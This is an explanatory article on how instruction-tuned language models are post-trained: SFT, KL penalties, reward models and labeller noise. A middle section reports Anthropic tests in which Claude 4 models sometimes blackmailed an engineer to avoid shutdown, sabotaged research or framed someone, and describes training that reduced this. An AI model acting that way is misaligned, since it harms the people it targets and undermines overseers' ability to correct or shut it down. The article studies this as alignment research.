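# Human feedback training of instruction-tuned decoder-only language models: methods, effects on outputs, and which tasks need it

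## What does it mean to align a language model with human feedback?

Large language models learn to write by predicting text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between answers from the model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the second. In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, and it later used the method for ChatGPT.

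Almost all of these models are decoder-only, meaning they are transformer neural networks that predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. Everything done to such a model after its first, long round of training to predict text is called post-training.

### Text as a chain of predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field. In English, most tokens are whole words. Text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. For example, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, counts 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

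Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(w₁ w₂ … w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁ … w_T₋₁)

In the textbook's running example, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 after the words "So long and thanks for", and "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" is added. The probability of continuing with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives the probability of a complete response to a prompt. Post-training changes these probabilities, making some responses more likely and others less likely.

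To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a special token that marks the end. Always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives generic, repetitive text that is the same every time. Jurafsky and Martin explain that drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probability often spoils sentences, because each odd token is rare but there are so many of them that one is often drawn.

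The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, written τ. The network's raw output is a score u for each token, and a function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. Temperature divides the scores first:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

For a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the effect looks like this:

| Token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
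| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A low temperature brings the model close to greedy decoding, and a high one makes the token probabilities more even. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens or the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). As a rule of thumb, Barolo suggests 0.3 to 0.7 for work that needs consistency, such as classification, and 1.0 to 1.5 for creative writing.

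### Continuing a text and answering a request

Pretraining, the first round of training, uses text mostly from the web. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. At each position in the text, training raises the probability of the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever prompt it is given.

The standard illustration compares how GPT-3, a base model, and InstructGPT responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 produces what would fit the pattern if the prompt were text on some webpage. A page with one exercise of this kind may well have a list of them. InstructGPT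 answered the prompt. Its reply began, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw," and added that they sent the pictures home for everyone to see.

A base model can still have the knowledge to answer. If the prompt is a question followed by "A:", as in a list of frequently asked questions, the answer is the most likely continuation, and a good base model will produce it. Users got GPT-3 to do a lot of work by arranging prompts this way. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the later training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone, and notes that this training took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Lambert remarks that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the mix of pretraining data, so a base model of 2026 would probably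 differ less from an instruction-tuned model than GPT-3's reply suggests.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been further trained on requests and answers. It still works by continuing a sequence of tokens. A chat template is a fixed format that turns a list of messages into one string, with markers showing where each message begins and who is speaking. The usual roles are the user, the assistant and the system, whose messages give standing instructions on how the model should behave. After the user's message, the template adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, so the most likely continuation is a reply.

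Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains why these markers matter. Without the one that opens the assistant's turn, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Two of the guide's examples, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, come from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's. A developer can also write the first words of the reply and have the model continue from there, which helps when the output must have a fixed form. Comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version need to account for the template, because part of any difference may come from the prompt format.

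### What counts as aligned

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, calls the pretraining objective "misaligned" because it rewards predicting the next token on a webpage, while users want a model that follows their instructions helpfully and safely. The paper also points out that making a model bigger does not by itself bring it closer to what users intend. This makes sense because web text contains errors, abuse and invented facts, and a model that gets better at predicting web text will also get better at predicting those.

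For a working definition of the goal, Ouyang and colleagues borrowed three words from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. A model should be:

- helpful: it helps users solve their task;
- honest: it does not make up information or mislead the user;
- harmless: it does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment.

The definition covers unstated wishes as well as stated ones. Someone who asks for a summary does not usually add that it should contain no invented facts.

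The three aims can conflict. OpenAI acknowledged that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, because it will also follow instructions to produce something unsafe, and that solving this means teaching it to refuse some requests. Honesty is difficult for a different reason, which is that the training data records which answer people preferred, and people can prefer a false one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example adapted from a widely used set of comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. The question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the preferred answer claims that all processed foods in bottles are called "smoothies" in the US. They comment that such data still seems to help as long as the preferred answer is better than the rejected one, though in this case the rejected answer was simply "Yes."

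The human feedback used to train InstructGPT came from a team of about 40 contractors, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of this group, not to any broader notion of human values. In this literature, "aligned" is best read as meaning that a model's outputs fit the preferences of particular judges on particular prompts.

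### The three stages and where they came from

InstructGPT's recipe has three stages, and most later recipes build on it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example responses, by raising the probability of those responses. Preference modelling collects people's choices between responses to the same prompt and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Optimisation then trains the SFT model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

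The idea of learning from people's choices is older than chatbots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward written as a formula, such as points in a game. For many tasks, nobody can write that formula. Lambert gives the example of poetry, where it is easy to judge which of two poems is better but hard to write a masterpiece. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues applied learning from choices to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in which the program behaved better, and a model of their choices replaced the game's score.

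Daniel Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2019, training them to continue text in a given style and to summarise. Summarisation remained the main test task for a while, notably in work by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues say they follow the method of these two papers, but they applied it to a wider range of tasks, since their prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, who made many kinds of requests. In January 2022 OpenAI made the resulting models the default in its paid service for developers.

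Training recipes have since become longer. The textbook's January 2026 draft lists three stages, starting with pretraining. Its August 2026 draft lists four, adding reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that leading models now go through many rounds of post-training and their makers no longer publish the full details.

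### Measuring how far a model has moved

The optimisation stage needs a brake. A reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgement, and if training pushes too hard against it, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge the model in training (the policy) for drifting away from it. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: take the responses the policy produces, ask of each how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. For a prompt x and responses y,

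KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ_y policy(y | x) × log [ policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) ]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, one polite and one curt, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for the polite reply and 0.1 for the curt one. With natural logarithms the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

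The divergence would be zero if the policy had stayed at 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.637 if it had moved to 0.99 and 0.01. If the reference model had instead given the polite reply a probability of only 0.01, raising it to 0.5 would give a divergence of 1.61, over four times that of the move from 0.5 to 0.9. The penalty is therefore largest when the policy favors responses that the reference model would almost never have produced.

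KL divergence is not symmetric, although people often call it "KL distance". Swapping the two models in the first example gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. A constant called beta sets how much the divergence counts against the reward. With beta at 0.1, the move from 0.5 to 0.9 must raise the reward by at least 0.037 to be worth making.

### How a decoder-only model classifies

Everything so far concerns written answers, which were mostly what InstructGPT's customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues categorized 45.6% of the prompts used to train its reward model as generation and only 3.5% as classification, where the answer is one label from a fixed list. A decoder-only model can also do classification, in two quite different ways.

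One way to classify text with a language model is to treat the label as the next word. Jurafsky and Martin put the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" in a prompt that stops just before naming its sentiment, then choose whichever of "positive" and "negative" the model gives the higher probability. If those probabilities were 0.30 and 0.10, dividing each by their sum would give 0.75 for positive. This method needs no further training, but the result depends on the wording of the prompt and the words chosen as labels. Listing the options by letter and ending the prompt with an open bracket helps, because the next token is then almost certain to be one of the letters. Asking a chatbot for a label is similar but less constrained, since the model may wrap the label in a sentence or decline to give one.

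The other way drops the vocabulary altogether. Inside the network, each token has a hidden state, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that the network computes from that token and the ones before it. Normally a final layer turns the last hidden state into scores for every token in the vocabulary. A developer can replace that layer with a much smaller linear layer that gives one score per label:

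scores = W h + b

where h is the hidden state of the last token and W and b are numbers to be learned from labelled examples. The last token is the natural choice because, in a left-to-right model, only its hidden state can draw on the whole text. The output is always one of the labels. The price is a set of labelled examples, and a classifier that can no longer explain itself in words.

The distinction matters for deciding which tasks need preference training, because this training changes token probabilities and the first method reads its answer directly from them. With a linear layer, preference training can affect the answer only by changing the hidden states, which the new layer then learns to use from the labelled examples.

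Encoder models such as BERT, long a common choice for classification, learn by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. They output a list of numbers for each token, and developers fine-tune them on labelled examples. Encoders don't write responses, so people have none to compare.

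## What does fine-tuning on demonstrations do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of InstructGPT's recipe, continues the next-token prediction of pretraining, but on demonstrations.

### The loss

For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to the response's tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

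Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and their mean, the loss, is about 0.34. A token with probability 1 would add nothing. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity, which here is 1.41. A model choosing evenly between two tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 2.

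To lower the loss, training raises the score of each demonstrated token and lowers the scores of all the others. The upward push is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so a token with probability 0.5 gets five times the push of one with probability 0.9. SFT therefore changes a model most where the demonstration differs from what the model would have written.

The sum covers only the response. Developers "mask" the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the loss, because the model needs to learn to answer users rather than predict what they will ask. The model still reads the prompt, since every probability in the formula depends on it. For conversations with several turns, the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* describes two common choices, which are to count only the assistant's last reply or all of its replies. The marker that ends a reply normally counts too, so the model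 learns when to stop.

An exercise in the chapter shows the effect on the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model. At the start, the base model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops. SFT uses a lower learning rate than pretraining, so each step moves the weights less. OLMo 2's developers used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for pretraining and 0.00001 for SFT.

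During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even when it would have written something different. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training faster because the network can process every position of a finished text at once. Researchers also use it because the demonstration's next token is a sensible target only after the demonstration's earlier ones. If the demonstration is "Paris is the capital" and the model would have started with "The", it should not learn to write "is" after "The".

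In use, the model continues from its own output rather than from a demonstration. One odd token can lead it into text unlike anything in the demonstrations, where further odd tokens are more likely. If every token had a 1% chance of sending a response permanently off course, a 200-token response would stay on course only 13% of the time. Real models often recover, but polished demonstrations don't train them to do so. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by training the model on its own responses.

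### When a worse loss comes with better answers

When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, GPT-3's customers seldom sent plain instructions, so the company had its contractors write prompts as well as responses. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts that matched the uses people had described when applying for access. The SFT dataset combined these with customers' prompts, for a total of about 13,000 training prompts.

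Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After the first epoch, the model was overfitting as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations, but its human ratings and reward model scores kept improving. The researchers used the reward model scores to choose the final supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

The two measures can diverge because the loss depends on the probability of one particular wording. If half of all good replies to a request open with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and a model gives each a probability of 0.5, its average loss on that token is 0.69. If more training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss rises to 1.20, though no reader would find the replies worse. A long response has many such choices. The held-out loss also doesn't measure which departures from the demonstration matter, since a wrong date may raise it no more than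 an unexpected synonym.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, saw the same pattern in a different model. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse, while ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers went up. They chose by hand which version to keep, using 50 test prompts.

Perplexity seems to be more useful for choosing data. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 SFT models on datasets for code, mathematics and general tasks. Perplexity consistently predicted how well the training would work, often better than the similarity between the training data and the test did. This finding is about comparing datasets, so it doesn't make the loss a good measure of the finished model's quality.

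### Does SFT only teach style?

LIMA was Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues took 750 from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts and a uniform style of response. They were testing what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to users.

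Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or called a tie in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of those with GPT-4. LIMA's training set had no conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when tested on them. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, it failed in 1 of 46. By contrast, training a smaller model on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades that ChatGPT gave the model's answers.

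These results show that a strong base model needs few examples to become a passable assistant. They don't show that LIMA equalled its rivals, since ties count in its favor and GPT-4 won 57% of the time. Zhou and colleagues say that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak answer.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in token probabilities. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the aligned model's token. For Llama 2 and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic or safety-related, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". The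 two models mostly agreed on names, numbers and other factual content. Llama 2's chat version had gone through RLHF, but results were similar for two other pairs whose aligned models had only had SFT.

The agreement is partly a product of the method, because the base model predicts each token from what the aligned model has written so far. Lin and colleagues note that the base model can answer a question fluently once it is given an opening like "Thank you for asking! The", but it might never write that opening on its own. Even at 92.2% agreement, a 100-token answer has about eight places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token, and one of those may determine whether the model helps or refuses. The differences are also largest in the first few tokens, which influence everything after them.

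If base models mostly lack the right style, a prompt might supply it. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that puts a system prompt and as few as three example answers before the user's question, without changing the base model's weights. The examples are polite and well organized, with detailed lists and a closing summary. On a set of 1,000 instructions, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, which was trained with SFT and RLHF.

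*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found, however, that models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task got far more answers right on that task than a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-style model's responses to the mathematics problems, even though many were wrong. This weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, which also came from judges comparing responses. Judges can prefer a response for its style, which SFT changes easily, and miss a gap in ability.

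Part of the dispute is about what the hypothesis means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have variously cited how few examples a model needs, how few of its weights must change, and how much a prompt alone can do. Critics took the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after very little training, and showed that on many tasks it doesn't. The paper proposes a definition based on how much information one must add to a pretrained model for it to do a task well. It draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does a job. The amount needed is often just kilobytes, whereas the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. But the right few kilobytes can be hard to find, and they can make a large difference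 to what the model does.

Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work that traces instruction-following to the final layers, which would be consistent with a change of style. Harada and colleagues found that weight changes in the middle layers tracked performance gains most closely. Many of their models were trained for mathematics and code, so the two findings may describe different kinds of learning.

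The hypothesis holds up best for ordinary chat. According to the RLHF Book, small, focused datasets can work well for chat when harder skills such as mathematics and code are left out. For a general model, it recommends around a million prompts as a base for later stages, though returns diminish quickly beyond that. Large synthetic datasets, written by models, now work best on most tasks.

### What a demonstration cannot express

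SFT has no negative examples, so a demonstration can show a refusal but can't mark a particular harmful answer as bad. LIMA's training set had 13 demonstrations of full or partial refusals, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when the bad intent was only implied. When one user complained about a neighbor's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food, LIMA recommended a drug and claimed to have used it on dogs itself. Zhou and colleagues had removed first-person answers from their Stack Exchange data, so the claim probably came from patterns learned in pretraining, which nothing in the SFT loss specifically penalized.

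The loss lowers the probability of every token that the demonstrator didn't use, in proportion to how likely the model was to produce it, regardless of how bad it is. Suppose a model opens a reply with "Sure" half the time, "Certainly" 40% of the time and an insult 1% of the time. If the demonstration opens with "Sure", the downward push on "Certainly" is 40 times the push on the insult. With many responses to the same prompt, the model would learn the mix of openings that people use, but usually there is only one, and the loss treats it as the only right answer. Comparisons between responses can supply the missing information about which answers are worse, since they include a rejected answer and don't penalize answers that nobody compared.

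The model also learns to imitate the demonstrators' mistakes. Developers can reduce this by generating several responses to each prompt and training only on the good ones, but the discarded responses have no effect on the loss, so the model doesn't learn what was wrong with them.

Demonstrations that state facts can also teach a model to make facts up. Suppose a prompt asks when a small museum opened, and a contractor looks it up and writes "1887". If the model met this fact in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to use what it knows. If it didn't, the loss still pushes it to write "1887", and it may learn to give a confident year when asked about other museums. The contractor can't solve this in general by writing "I don't know", because they can't see which facts the model has learned. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites several studies in which forcing new knowledge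 into a model during fine-tuning made it invent more facts.

An experiment at Anthropic also supports this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the contents of Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its Claude models should think and behave. They wrote documents about the constitution, then turned each one into a chat in which the assistant gives the same information in answer to a user's question. Models trained on the documents recalled more facts and made up fewer than models trained on the chats. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that models normally learn facts from documents, whereas a chat about unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant is a character who makes things up.

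### Reasoning traces and mid-training

Many demonstrations now contain a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. People rarely write down thousands of words of their thinking, so the traces usually come from a stronger model. In early 2025, DeepSeek used responses from its R1 model to train smaller models to reason in the same way. Traces that include a mistake and its correction give the model practice at recovering from errors, which polished answers don't. But SFT gives the final answer very little weight. If a three-token answer follows 3,000 tokens of working, it makes up about a thousandth of the tokens in the loss. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check can reward the answer directly.

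Developers also put worked solutions and instructions into mid-training, a late phase of pretraining that uses smaller amounts of better-chosen text. Mid-training uses the same loss as SFT, usually without masking the prompts, so the two differ partly in format and timing. A 2026 "base model" may therefore already have been trained on many demonstrations. If it then needs only a little SFT, that is weaker evidence about what ordinary web text teaches, which complicates the argument over superficial alignment.

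### Which demonstrations carry over to new situations

*Teaching Claude Why* was prompted by tests with fictional scenarios, in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training at the time used ordinary chats, but in the scenarios the model acted on its own with tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model lacked guidance for this setting, so it did what its pretraining text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

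The obvious remedy was to demonstrate good behavior in similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up a chance to act unethically, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tried to improve the responses. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

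| Demonstrations | Tokens of training data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Assistant behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the explicit reasoning, they generated the responses with added instructions in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant did the right thing in both the plain and the improved transcripts, so the difference came from its explanation. The reasoning was in the visible response because the models' separate thinking mode was off.

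How the loss works may explain part of this. Claude already behaved well in most of these scenarios, so its own unassisted responses would have had high probabilities and taught it little. Responses written under special instructions are less probable once those instructions are removed. Consistent with this, training had a larger effect when the prompt told the model to be ruthless and the demonstrated response was still good.

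The result from the advice data is more impressive because the data looks so different from the test. The user has the dilemma, and the assistant has no tools and takes no action. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior, whereas training on scenarios like the test mostly improved scores on the test. Response quality mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to better fit the constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

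Training on documents before the chat stage helped too. A large set of texts about the constitution, with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Gains from documents of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. The experiments used mid-sized and small Claude models and a limited set of scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work.

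Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment about alignment training as a whole, not a test of the advice data. Both teams agree that training on the desired behavior can easily produce a narrow fix, but they differ on how far better data has solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues had also found one gap that good demonstrations didn't close. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with their methods, still gave different answers about its values depending on whether the question asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think.

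## How are people's comparisons turned into a reward model?

Reward models learn to score responses by training on comparisons, in which a person reads several responses to the same prompt and says which are better. The responses usually come from the SFT model, so the comparisons cover mistakes the model makes.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

A score out of 100 looks more informative than a choice between two responses, which gives only one bit. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Half of the work was numerical estimates or ratings, and the other half was choices between two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices, so that they could count errors in the same way. Comparing was faster and had a lower error rate in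 all seven tasks, including these four:

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no right answer, so "error" there means disagreement between participants. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. Scoring also requires a consistent scale, and one person's 7 may be another's 5. Rating taglines is probably the task most like judging a chatbot's responses. Comparing taglines instead of scoring them reduced disagreement only slightly, but it took about a quarter less time.

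Other research also finds that people agree more when they compare items than when they score them. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites work from 2007 in which people judging generated text took longer and agreed less when scoring than when ranking. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But comparisons alone can't show whether the best painting is any good, so Zhao and colleagues set the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on.

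Comparing responses is also easier than writing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that qualities such as tone, safety and creativity are hard to capture in a single "correct" demonstration.

### How OpenAI collected the comparisons

InstructGPT's labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, first read a prompt and worked out what the user probably wanted, skipping prompts that were too unclear. They rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. Then they ranked all the responses from best to worst, with ties allowed. The reward model learned only from the rankings.

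Labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking 4 responses gave 6 pairs and ranking 9 gave 36. With about 33,000 training prompts, the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped ties.

In a ranking of 9 responses, each response appears in 8 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data because it trained on the same responses repeatedly. They solved this by putting all pairs from one prompt in the same batch, so that those pairs contribute to a single update. This also takes less computation, because the model processes each response once instead of once per pair.

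### From choices to scores

To learn scores from choices, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, then

p(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

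loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model scores response A one point above response B, it predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer A. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller prefers A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller prefers B.

| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that A is preferred | Loss if labeller chose A | Loss if labeller chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
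| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. As in SFT, the adjustment is in proportion to one minus the probability the model gives the recorded choice. If 73% of labellers prefer A and 27% prefer B, the adjustments cancel out when A's score is 1 higher than B's. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs, so a prompt with 36 pairs had the same weight as one with 6.

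Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would leave every probability and loss unchanged. Because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, the data doesn't show how responses to different prompts compare. A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for a tax answer doesn't mean the poem is better. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

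### Turning a language model into a scorer

Developers usually make a reward model by giving a language model a new last layer, as they do for classification. They remove the unembedding layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and add a layer that outputs one number:

r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here h is again the hidden state at the last token, and the model learns w and b in training. The constant b cancels out of the loss.

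In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the hidden state h has 4,096 numbers. Liu, Shi and Sun note that if h were fixed, finding the weights w would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' hidden states. In practice, training also changes the rest of the network, so the hidden states come to represent features that help predict the labels.

OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model to train InstructGPT models of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and using it would have required far more compute.

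### How noisy the labels are

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. A second group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how well reward models generalize between people by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the models learned something the labellers shared, though all of them had gone through the same hiring process.

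Whether 72.4% is the best possible result depends on how labellers disagree, not only on how often. Suppose every pair has a better response and each labeller independently picks it 84% of the time. Two labellers will then agree on about 73% of pairs, and a perfect reward model would match 84% of labels. Now suppose labellers always agree on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They will still agree about 73% of the time, but no reward model can match more than about 73% of labels. The reported figures are consistent with both cases. Most of the comparisons had only one labeller, to save money, so the training data can't be used to identify the pairs on which labellers would disagree.

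### Whose preferences these are

Nineteen of InstructGPT's labellers answered a demographic survey. About three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. More than 96% of the training data was in English.

The researchers' preferences also shaped the data. The researchers chose labellers partly for how well they agreed with the researchers' rankings, wrote the instructions, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat. They told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. OpenAI's customers also influenced the data, since they wrote most of the prompts. For much of the project, these customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI's employees. The labellers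 had to guess what the customers wanted and couldn't see where a response would be used.

A single score also averages over people who want different things. Suppose 73% of labellers firmly prefer a blunt answer and 27% firmly prefer a gentle one. The reward model learns to score the blunt answer 1 point higher, as it would if every labeller slightly preferred the blunt answer and chose it 73% of the time. When labellers are split like this, training a policy to raise its score will push it towards an answer that about a quarter of them dislike.

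Some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. If three labellers rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score, as it would if the labellers had no preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, they suggest giving more weight to labellers from that group. They also suggest models that can adapt to different groups' preferences, though a model adapted to one group could still affect people outside it.

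### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

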